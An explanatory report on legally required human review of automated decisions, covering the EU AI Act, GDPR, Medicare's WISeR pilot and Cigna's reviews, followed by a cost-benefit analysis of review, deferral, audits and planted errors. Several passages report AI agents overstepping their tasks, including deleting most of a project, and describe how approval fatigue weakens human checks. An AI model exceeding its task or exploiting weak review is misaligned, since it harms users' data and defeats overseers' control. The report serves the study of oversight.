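In several fields, the law requires people to check what software proposes. Regulators, courts and journalists sometimes obtain records of these reviews. The records cover real decisions, but the people who keep them rarely design them to show how well the reviewers did.

### What current rules require

Some laws require a company to make human oversight possible, while others require a person to review each decision. A factory meets the looser requirement by installing a stop button and training someone to use it, but it meets the stricter one only if an inspector signs off on every item before it leaves the building.

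Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that scores loan applicants or sorts emergency patients by urgency. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for faults, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Neither article requires a person to review every loan decision. For software that identifies people at a distance, for example by picking a face out of a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

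Under the original Act, Article 14 would have applied from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It is therefore too early for records of how well this kind of oversight works.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Human review is therefore mostly on request, and whether Article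 22 applies depends largely on how "solely" is interpreted. If a bank clerk signs every refusal without reading it, the European Data Protection Supervisor would regard the decisions as automated. Similarly, the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

American insurance rules come closest to requiring review of each decision. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to traditional Medicare, must have a physician or another qualified health professional review any denial on medical grounds before issuing it. California has had a similar law for health insurers since 2025. Ziegler (2026) recounts that journalists published an investigation of the Medicare Advantage plans' denial algorithms in 2023, that more than fifty members of Congress then asked for tighter oversight,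 and that a Senate subcommittee examined the three largest insurers and concluded that more intervention was needed. Techdirt's *Feds Have Warned Medicare Insurers That ‘AI’ Can’t Be Used* (2024) reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, sent all these insurers a memo in early 2024 warning them about denying care by algorithm.

The American rules cover only denials, so an insurer may let software approve treatments without human review. The reasoning is that a wrong denial can leave a patient without care, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. That is usually true, but a wrong approval can also harm the patient, for example by leading to needless back surgery.

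### How WISeR works

Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot is the best-documented recent example of this kind of review. It introduced *prior authorization*, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment, to a programme that had rarely used it. The pilot began on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. It covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections into the spine for back pain, but exempts emergency care. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) notes that doctors may instead treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed afterwards, at the risk of not being paid.

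The new step can be a burden even for patients who eventually get their treatment. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February his clinic told him on arrival that he needed approval first. He went home and came back about a month later, so he drove ten hours in total for one injection.

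In each state a private company reviews the requests, and CMS invited these contractors to use AI. The software may approve a request but may not refuse one. Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial. A refusal therefore requires a clinician's approval, which is more than a chance to veto it.

The contractors' pay gives them a reason to refuse requests. They receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, puts that share at up to 20 percent. The companies that normally process Medicare claims are instead reimbursed for their costs. As safeguards, CMS denies a contractor its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and reduces its overall payments if it scores badly for speed and accuracy.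 But bad scores reduce those payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to a CMS guide that EFF obtained.

The loss of payment on appeal deters contractors only if people appeal. Figures linked in Terzo (2026), *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, suggest that most don't. In Medicare Advantage plans in 2024, nine in ten denials were never appealed, although four in five appeals succeeded. Suppose a WISeR contractor refuses 100 procedures worth $1,000 each and receives 20 percent of that amount. If patients appeal and win at the same rates, they appeal ten refusals and win eight. The contractor gives up $1,600 and keeps $18,400, even if many of the other 92 refusals were just as wrong. Patients in WISeR may behave differently, partly because their doctors can resubmit a request with more documents instead of appealing.

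The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the contractors. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress first.

### What the released records show

EFF asked CMS for records about the pilot in January 2026 and sued in March, after the agency missed its deadlines. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced the roughly 1,000 pages EFF published in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduced the more than 800 pages it published in October.

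The September records show long delays. Contractors were supposed to answer within 72 hours but often did not, and one request waited 83 days. Doctors in Ohio complained that patients in severe pain were waiting weeks for an answer. Hanson cites a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, where approval alone took four to eight weeks. Before the pilot, patients there usually had the procedure done within about two weeks.

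The total number of denials is too uncertain to rely on. EFF writes that two contractors refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, while Terzo, citing the same release, gives 5,944 refusals by two contractors. They may have counted different things. EFF also reports that Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. In Texas, by contrast, about 62 percent of requests were approved at the first attempt and 84 percent after further review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

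As a rough comparison, private insurers' denial rates ranged from 2 to 25 percent in 2025, according to an analysis reported by Hughes (2026) in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*. The final rate in Texas, 16 percent, is within that range, and the rate in Washington is about twice the top of it. CMS chose the services in WISeR because it suspected that many of them are wasteful, so a high denial rate does not by itself prove bad review.

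Of every 100 requests in Texas, 38 were refused at first, and 22 of those, more than half, later succeeded. One possible explanation is incomplete paperwork, which a doctor can correct and resubmit. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* attributes most refusals in the company's own cases to this. If the same is true in Texas, many of the first refusals were correct under the rules but had little to do with medicine, and a clinician's training would add little to the check. The other explanation is that reviewers wrongly refused requests that were complete from the start.

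CMS itself was worried. The October records contain letters that it sent to four of the six contractors between January and March:

| Contractor | State | What CMS complained of | The company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility; had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Technical faults after a late start; clinical review unaffected |
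| Virtix | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters; "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |

CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay and ordered Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its slow responses. Health Care Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* describes the order to Virtix as the agency's first acknowledgement that the pilot was failing. Virtix has since reported that its average response time fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week, so a rushed start probably caused some of the delays.

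About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. This did not break the rule on human review, because the rule applies only to refusals. But until the software was ready, neither it nor a clinician checked the requests in Ohio, and doctors still had to send in the forms.

CMS has publicly told its critics that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay, following "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures". The Dispute Index notes that CMS said this before the October release. CMS's statement also does not answer EFF's objection that the clinicians may lack the time or authority to overrule the software. A clinician could sign every refusal, as the rule requires, without changing any of them.

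### Fewer treatments, for unknown reasons

The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, using health records from 2024 to mid-2026. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises their method and estimates, and Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the unadjusted changes:

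| Services | Change in pilot states | Change elsewhere | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −15% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% | About −20% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% | No significant change |

The last row matters because the pilot states might have been cutting back on such treatments for some other reason. If so, the services that CMS had planned to include but then left out should have fallen too. They did grow somewhat less in the pilot states than elsewhere, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The approval requirement therefore probably caused most of the drop in the other two rows.

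The effect on injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first three months to about 9 percent in the next three. For the other services, it shrank from 21 to 18 percent. Barnett, quoted in the Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), thinks doctors may be adapting quickly, in which case the extra paperwork might do little to change who gets care.

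Part of the early drop may reflect injections that were delayed rather than never given. If approval had delayed every injection by 19 days, the first quarter would have lost about 21 percent of its injections and the second quarter none, because injections delayed from March would have replaced those pushed into July. Injections were still down 9 percent in the second quarter, so a constant delay can't fully explain the drop. Some injections probably never happened, either because a reviewer refused them or because the doctor decided not to request approval.

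Nobody knows whether the patients who went without injections needed them, which Neprash calls the key question that the study cannot yet answer. Suppose doctors would normally have given 1,000 injections and gave 850. If 140 of the missing 150 would have done nothing, the pilot spared those patients a useless spinal injection and saved public money. If 140 would have relieved serious pain, it did a lot of harm. The measured fall would be 15 percent either way. To find out, researchers would have to track how the patients who went without fared, or have independent specialists judge a sample of the refused requests.

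The study measures the effect of the whole arrangement, including the forms, the waiting, the software and the clinicians, so it cannot isolate the AI's contribution. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, says the limited evidence from private insurers suggests that they refuse more requests when they use AI. It adds that little is known about AI's accuracy at this task.

### What is missing about the reviewers

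The released records would not show whether the software in WISeR learned a misleading correlation. EFF notes that little is known about how the algorithms work or what data their developers used to train them. The delays and blank letters are ordinary administrative failures that would have happened even with sound software. The refusal patterns that CMS questioned at Virtix could have come from a bad model, a strict reading of the rules, poor documentation by local doctors or the contractor's financial interest in refusing.

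A bad correlation could get in through the training data. Suppose a company trains a model on past decisions by insurers, who often refused requests with short clinical notes. Small rural practices tend to write short notes because they have fewer staff, so the model would approve requests from large hospitals automatically and send those from rural practices to a clinician as doubtful. The clinician would open a file, see a short note and agree that the case was poorly documented. Each refusal might look defensible, and only a comparison of equally ill patients from rural practices and large hospitals would show that the software was treating the two groups differently. This invented example has the same structure as the health algorithm that predicted bills.

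The published accounts of the records also omit how long clinicians spent on each refusal and how often they disagreed with the software. The number of refusals doesn't show how often they disagreed. If the software approves 600 of 1,000 requests and passes 400 to clinicians, who refuse 350, the clinicians have changed the outcome for 50 patients. If the software approves 650 and the clinicians refuse all 350 that reach them, the totals are the same, but the clinicians have changed nothing. A contractor could distinguish these cases by recording what the software recommended, when the clinician opened the file and what the clinician decided.

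Even a disagreement rate would not show whether the clinicians were right to disagree, as the car parts buyers' overrides illustrate. To find that out, someone would have to judge the cases independently.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In an earlier case, journalists did find out how long the reviewers took. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 on a system called PxDx at the health insurer Cigna. The system checked whether the test or procedure on a claim was on Cigna's list of those acceptable for the diagnosis. If it was not, the system passed the claim to a Cigna doctor to refuse. Many states require a doctor to examine such claims before an insurer rejects them on medical grounds.

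Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a patient's record, let alone disagree with the system about it. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours instead of about 100. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that reviewers could sign off 50 claims at a time, which explains the speed.

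Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, that it helped the company pay doctors faster for common and fairly inexpensive tests, and that the check took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. The last point is partly fair, because a patient whose insurer rejects a claim for a blood test has already had the test, but the patient may now have to pay for it. If the list was correct, the refusals may have been correct too, and a longer review would then have changed few of them.

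The company's reply also limits what the case can show about AI. PxDx used a list of acceptable procedures that somebody wrote, so it had no correlations to learn. The case is relevant to the legal duty because it shows that, even when a doctor is required to review each refusal, doctors can sign 300,000 of them with almost no review, and only someone with access to the timings would notice. WISeR's records may yet include such timings, since CMS is still releasing documents.

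### Who should answer for the decision

A signature also determines who is blamed, and people disagree about whether that is a good reason to require one. Physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that clinicians must be responsible for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. A good reason for this is that these decisions involve more than prediction. Software might correctly forecast that an operation will give an 85-year-old six more months of life, most of them in hospital, but whether those months are worth having depends on what the patient wants. The patient also needs someone who can explain the choice, answer questions and be held to account for bad advice.

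But being responsible for a decision does not enable someone to check it. A cancer specialist cannot confirm a model's forecast by looking at the patient, and making the specialist liable for the forecast would not improve it. It seems more sensible to hold clinicians responsible for whether the treatment suits the patient, which they can judge, and to hold the developer or hospital responsible for the forecast's accuracy. In practice, these responsibilities are hard to separate when a patient has been harmed.

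Nicholson Price, a law professor who studies medical AI, argues for systems that developers have tested to work with little oversight from clinicians, backed by spot checks. His argument is strongest where specialists are scarce. Clinics without an eye specialist have the most to gain from a tool that reads eye scans, but the tool is of little use to them if it is safe only when a specialist checks each result. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that a safety plan that relies on a vigilant doctor is weaker than it looks. Developers who knew that no doctor would catch their errors would have to prove that the system worked without one.

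However, the proof may not hold in the next clinic. Models that scored well at one hospital have failed at others, and a hospital's own use of a model can change the outcomes the model predicts. Spot checks would catch some of the resulting errors, but only after they had reached patients. A clinic without specialists may also have nobody qualified to do the checks, unless it sends the scans elsewhere. Price's approach therefore suits tasks where the right answer becomes known fairly soon and a late correction still helps, but it suits irreversible treatment much less well.

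In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that when an automated system fails, the nearest person will be blamed, even if they had little control over what happened. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology and the company behind it, much as the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash protects the driver. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, although its choices had contributed to the crash. The employee behind the wheel later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

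The same case provides the best answer to Elish. The employee had the power to prevent harm but did not use it because she was looking at her phone. If monitors faced no consequences, some would watch even less carefully. So it matters how much a particular reviewer could have done. Someone with the relevant facts, enough time and the authority to refuse can fairly be held responsible for a careless approval. A doctor whose employer expects 50 signatures in ten seconds cannot prevent much, and most of the responsibility for those decisions belongs to whoever set the pace.

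For WISeR, that would mean looking at the contractors before the clinicians who sign for them. A contractor chooses the software, decides how many cases a clinician must finish in a day and earns money from refusals. It now loses that money only if a patient appeals and wins. If CMS also withheld payment for wrong refusals that patients never appealed, contractors would have a better reason to give their clinicians time to disagree with the software.

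## Decision analysis: which actions to review and how

Clinicians in WISeR review every refusal because the rules require it. Where no rule specifies which actions need review, an organisation has to work out which ones are worth a person's time.

### When review pays

Reviewing an action pays if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than what it costs:

p·c·L > k + d + (1 − p)·w·B

On the left, p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action, and L is the loss avoided by catching it. On the right, k is the cost of the review, mostly wages, and d is the loss from the delay. In the last term, w is the chance that the reviewer blocks a correct action, and B is the benefit of that action.

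In these three invented cases, the reviewer catches half of the wrong actions (c = 0.5) and blocks 5 percent of the right ones (w = 0.05):

| Action | p | L | k + d | B | Loss prevented | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a storage volume for good | 0.002 | $500,000 | $20 | $100 | $500 | about $25 |
| Pay a refund | 0.02 | $50 | $2 | $5 | $0.50 | about $2.25 |
| Delete a storage volume, with an undo | 0.002 | $1,000 | $20 | $100 | $1 | about $25 |

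The permanent deletion is worth reviewing even though only one in 500 such deletions is a mistake. The refund is ten times as likely to be wrong, but reviewing it costs more than it saves. If the company can undo the deletion, so that a mistake costs $1,000, reviewing the deletion also costs more than it saves.

For the permanent deletion, even a poor reviewer is worth having, because review saves more than it costs whenever c is above 2.5 percent. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. A reviewer with that rate would prevent $136 of expected loss per review but miss 86 percent of the wrong deletions, so the company would also have good reason to look for a better safeguard.

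*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simpler condition for software that reads financial documents. It compares the expected loss from accepting a figure unchecked with the cost of review plus the loss from errors that remain afterwards. No single confidence threshold therefore suits every field on a form. A wrong payment amount can do far more damage than a misspelt street name, so the amount is worth checking even when an error is much less likely.

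Reviewers also need to know how often the software is wrong. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment without human participants, an AI model checked documents that another AI had drafted. A full check took 27 minutes of notional time and a missed error added 10 hours, so checking every document saved time only if more than 4.5 percent of them contained an error. When the researchers told the model the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, had an outdated accuracy figure.

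### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the catch rate c as fixed, but it falls as reviewers get more requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity have described this effect, called approval fatigue, as a core vulnerability. Suppose the person who approves deletions must also approve refunds, and their catch rate falls from 17 to 5 percent, as the testers' did over a long session in Anthropic's experiment. Each deletion review then prevents $50 of loss instead of $170, so the refund checks cost the company more than the $2.25 in the table.

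People who receive fewer approval requests do not always review them more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do and when it had to ask. They received fewer requests to approve actions that overstepped the agent's task, but they approved more of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, users approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. A rule that tells the agent to ask postpones the decision, and the user may be no better prepared to make it when the request arrives.

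A single catch rate c also hides differences between kinds of error. A reviewer might catch 80 percent of obvious mistakes but almost none that come from a shortcut, because the features that led the model to the wrong answer also make that answer look plausible to the reviewer. If most of the serious errors come from shortcuts, an average catch rate of 50 percent greatly overstates the value of review.

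In an emergency, waiting for human review can cost more than the errors it would prevent. Suppose software closes a gas valve when it detects a leak. One closure in 100 is a false alarm that costs $20,000, and a reviewer would catch half of these, so review prevents an expected loss of $100 per closure. If the review takes three minutes and a real leak does $1,000 of damage a minute, the expected cost of the delay is nearly $3,000 per closure. It is better to close the valve immediately and let a person reopen it if the alarm was false.

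Even without an emergency, time spent reviewing one case delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this delay as a dollar cost for each minute of review. Suppose that cost is $2 a minute, a missed error costs $1,000, and review removes the remaining risk at a rate of 10 percent a minute. A draft with a 2 percent risk of error then warrants no review, while one with a 10 percent risk warrants about 16 minutes, which lowers its risk to 2 percent.

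These effects mostly reduce the number of actions worth reviewing, but errors that build on each other increase it. If an agent records the wrong delivery address, every later order may go to the wrong place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* presents a conceptual model in which the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions left unreviewed. When the basic harm per action is about a third of the cost of review, comparing the two would suggest reviewing nothing, but in the model it is best to review about a fifth of the actions. The model counts no harm from actions that a person has reviewed, so it probably overstates how much review is worthwhile.

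### What makes a reviewer effective

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. One is *causal power*, the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result. A broken stop button doesn't provide this, and neither does the right to object if managers ignore objections. Another is *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it.

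They also need *self-control*, the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or whose job is too dull for anyone to concentrate on, may lack it. Finally, they need *fitting intentions*, meaning that they must want to reduce the risk. A recruiter who has to prevent unfair treatment and also invite only the strongest candidates may find that these goals conflict.

If any of these is missing entirely, c falls to zero or close to it. Nobody at PocketOS had the power to stop a deletion that took nine seconds. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds has the power to stop them but cannot know enough about any of the cases. Sterz and colleagues find that the EU AI Act's article on human oversight covers power and knowledge fairly well but includes little directly about intentions. Employers can weaken reviewers' intentions by accident, for example by demanding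 extra paperwork from anyone who overrules the software.

The conditions are deliberately general, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that people can meet them to different degrees. This makes them useful for finding a fault in the design of a job, but a manager can't use them to estimate c, which requires a test with advice known to be wrong, as in the heart-sound experiment.

### Undo, delay and narrow permissions

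Making an action reversible lowers L, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. If one in ten wrong deletions goes unnoticed until the company can no longer undo it, the average loss is about $51,000 instead of $1,000, and review is again worth its cost. In this example, the company can safely drop the review only if people notice about 95 percent of the mistakes in time.

In the reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that included when users noticed, 83 percent noticed immediately and 10 percent only later, but people who never notice a loss rarely report one. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40 percent involved some permanent loss.

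The same researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and reverse it. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent saw nothing wrong, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

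YoloFS replaces many approvals of obscure commands with one review of the files that changed. This may also raise c, since a list of deleted files is easier to judge than a command such as "python3 setup.py". Undoing changes cannot help once a program has read a password and sent it to a stranger, so YoloFS still asks for approval before an agent opens sensitive files.

Narrowing an agent's permissions lowers p or L without a reviewer. An access token that cannot delete anything reduces p to zero for deletions, and a $50 limit on refunds caps L at that amount. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility, from looking up records to moving money and granting access to other agents. On this scale, an agent that reads records with no supervision is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve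 with one click, though the agent reading records can still be dangerous if they are confidential.

Restrictions that are too tight block legitimate work, and people respond by turning them off. In one case collected for the YoloFS paper, a user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

### Referring only the doubtful cases

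In the refund example, review is worth its cost when the chance of error exceeds about 9 percent. If the software can identify the refunds above that threshold, the company can send only those to a person. Under Chow's rule (1957), a case goes to review whenever the chance of error exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. This is the formula above with a perfect reviewer and no cost of delay.

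In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) consider a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. They assume that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as having an expert review a prediction, and that a false alarm is three times as bad as a review. An expert should therefore check a prediction that a day is safe when its chance of error exceeds 1 percent, and a prediction that a day is dangerous when its chance of error exceeds 33 percent.

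Chow's rule uses only the model's uncertainty, but the expert may be just as unsure about the same cases. *Learning to defer* is meant to solve this by training the software, partly on experts' decisions, to choose whether the model or the expert should handle each case. In Yu and colleagues' test, Chow's rule still did better, with an average daily cost of 0.42 times the cost of one review. Two versions of learning to defer cost 1.05 and 1.31 on the same scale, more than the 0.60 of a fully automatic system adjusted for the same costs. The comparison somewhat disadvantages learning to defer, because the researchers added it to a finished model instead of training the two together.

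A deferral system can also learn a shortcut. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested two learning-to-defer methods on data from eye patients and found that they could become biased towards referring cases with a particular label. Methods based on the model's uncertainty generally did better.

Referral improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the referred cases. Yu and colleagues put this break-even point at about 93 percent in one test, so referring cases to an expert who was right 90 percent of the time would have made the results less accurate. Referral could still reduce the total harm from errors if the expert caught more of the harmful misses.

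Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, tried selective referral on two models that read ultrasound videos of the heart. The models estimate the percentage of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that is pushed out with each beat. The researchers trained a separate program on past cases to predict how far off each estimate would be, and withheld the estimates with the largest predicted errors.

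EchoNet, the simpler model, was off by an average of 6.1 percentage points across all scans. The average error was 5.2 points for the half of the scans with the lowest predicted errors, and 3.9 points for the lowest fifth. A hospital that wanted an average error of 5 points could have accepted about 43 percent of EchoNet's estimates, though the margin of error runs from 26 to 89 percent. Cardiologists would have had to measure the remaining hearts themselves.

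The other model, PanEcho, was more accurate overall, but its internal activity did not reliably show which of its estimates were wrong. EchoNet's internal activity was a better guide to PanEcho's errors. This suggests that hospitals should not rely only on a model's own signals to decide when a doctor should review its estimates.

### Why a misled model can be confident

A model's confidence depends on how reliably its cues matched the label in training. In the earlier X-ray example, a model that follows only the mark on the film will be 95 percent confident about every patient. It will be just as confident at the hospital where the mark means nothing and half of its answers are wrong. If that hospital refers cases to a doctor only when the model's confidence is below 90 percent, no cases will be referred.

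Boland and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models trained on biased data tend to be overconfident, because an easy cue is enough to produce high confidence. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested how this affects referral, using five datasets with known spurious correlations. Withholding the least confident answers always raised average accuracy, but it often did little for the group on which the model was worst. In a test on pairs of sentences, withholding half of the answers raised accuracy from 77 to 95 percent in one group but only from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group. In a test on photographs of celebrities, withholding answers lowered accuracy in the worst group.

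In one dataset of chest X-rays, a drain or other device often accompanied fluid around the lungs. For the worst-performing group, stricter thresholds sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Referral improved accuracy for every group when Jones and colleagues first trained the models to perform about equally well on all of them, but that training required labels showing each training case's group.

Asking a model to state its confidence can be just as unhelpful. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested eight freely available models on questions about brain scans. For patients who had been treated for a brain tumour, no confidence threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5 percent or less, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. One medical model gave an average confidence of 95 percent but missed more than half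 of the abnormal scans.

Two of the models looked much safer on scans from healthy volunteers because they rarely reported a tumour there, but they were among those that missed the most tumours in patients. A hospital that tested the threshold mainly on healthy people could choose one of the worst models for its patients.

### Audits, planted errors and population monitoring

A *random audit* sends a sample of actions to a person regardless of the model's confidence, so it can find errors that referral misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated case review in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of the errors it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review, which also covers unflagged cases, raised the number to 25.

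Audits estimate p, but they need very large samples when errors are rare. If an auditor checks n independent actions and finds no errors, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. In the refund example, 33 correct refunds in a row would show, at that confidence level, that the error rate is below the 9 percent at which review becomes worthwhile. For the permanent deletion, review is worthwhile at any error rate above about one in 10,000, so the auditor would need roughly 30,000 correct deletions in a row. Few companies will ever have that many, so an audit is unlikely to justify dropping that review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds that similar cases, such as invoices from one supplier, should not count as independent.

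*Planted errors* measure c. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests that banks should occasionally insert a wrong proposal among the real ones, intercept it before it can take effect, and count how often reviewers reject it. If reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, the bank should classify the system as one that acts without approval, regardless of its settings. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies whose AI agents do AI research, and recommends publishing the share of planted flaws that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. It notes that no company has published such a test of the people who review what these monitors flag.

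Good planted errors are hard to design. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers with 100 errors inserted into ten psychology papers. The first attempts were so obvious that leading models quickly found them, so the researchers had to make subtler ones, partly by deleting important information. A bank that planted only payments with an extra zero would likewise overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Planted errors also don't measure w, the chance of blocking a right action. To measure that, the bank has to check how often reviewers reject proposals known to be correct.

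*Population monitoring* looks for patterns across many cases. Gaube and colleagues point out that some warning signs appear only at that level. Kabra and colleagues found one by grouping similar heart scans and comparing the average error in each group. Both models did worse on scans made with a contrast agent, a substance that makes the heart easier to see on ultrasound. EchoNet's average error on these scans was 14.8 points, and its estimates stayed between about 50 and 70 percent whatever the true value. These patients were more often obese and had weaker hearts on average. A cardiologist who saw a single estimate of 60 percent would have had little reason to question it, because that is a normal value.

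For this kind of error, monitoring can be a better use of money than action review, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a lender's software makes 10,000 decisions a year, and a misleading pattern makes 300 of them wrong, at a cost of $200 each. Reviewing every decision at $2 each would cost $20,000, and if reviewers caught 2 percent of these errors, they would save $1,200. An analyst who compares groups of customers for $10,000 a year, and finds and corrects the pattern after three months, would prevent 225 of the errors and save $45,000. The other 75 customers would already have received the wrong decision. A lender can usually reopen those cases and compensate the customers, but a hospital may be unable to reverse the harm from a wrong treatment.
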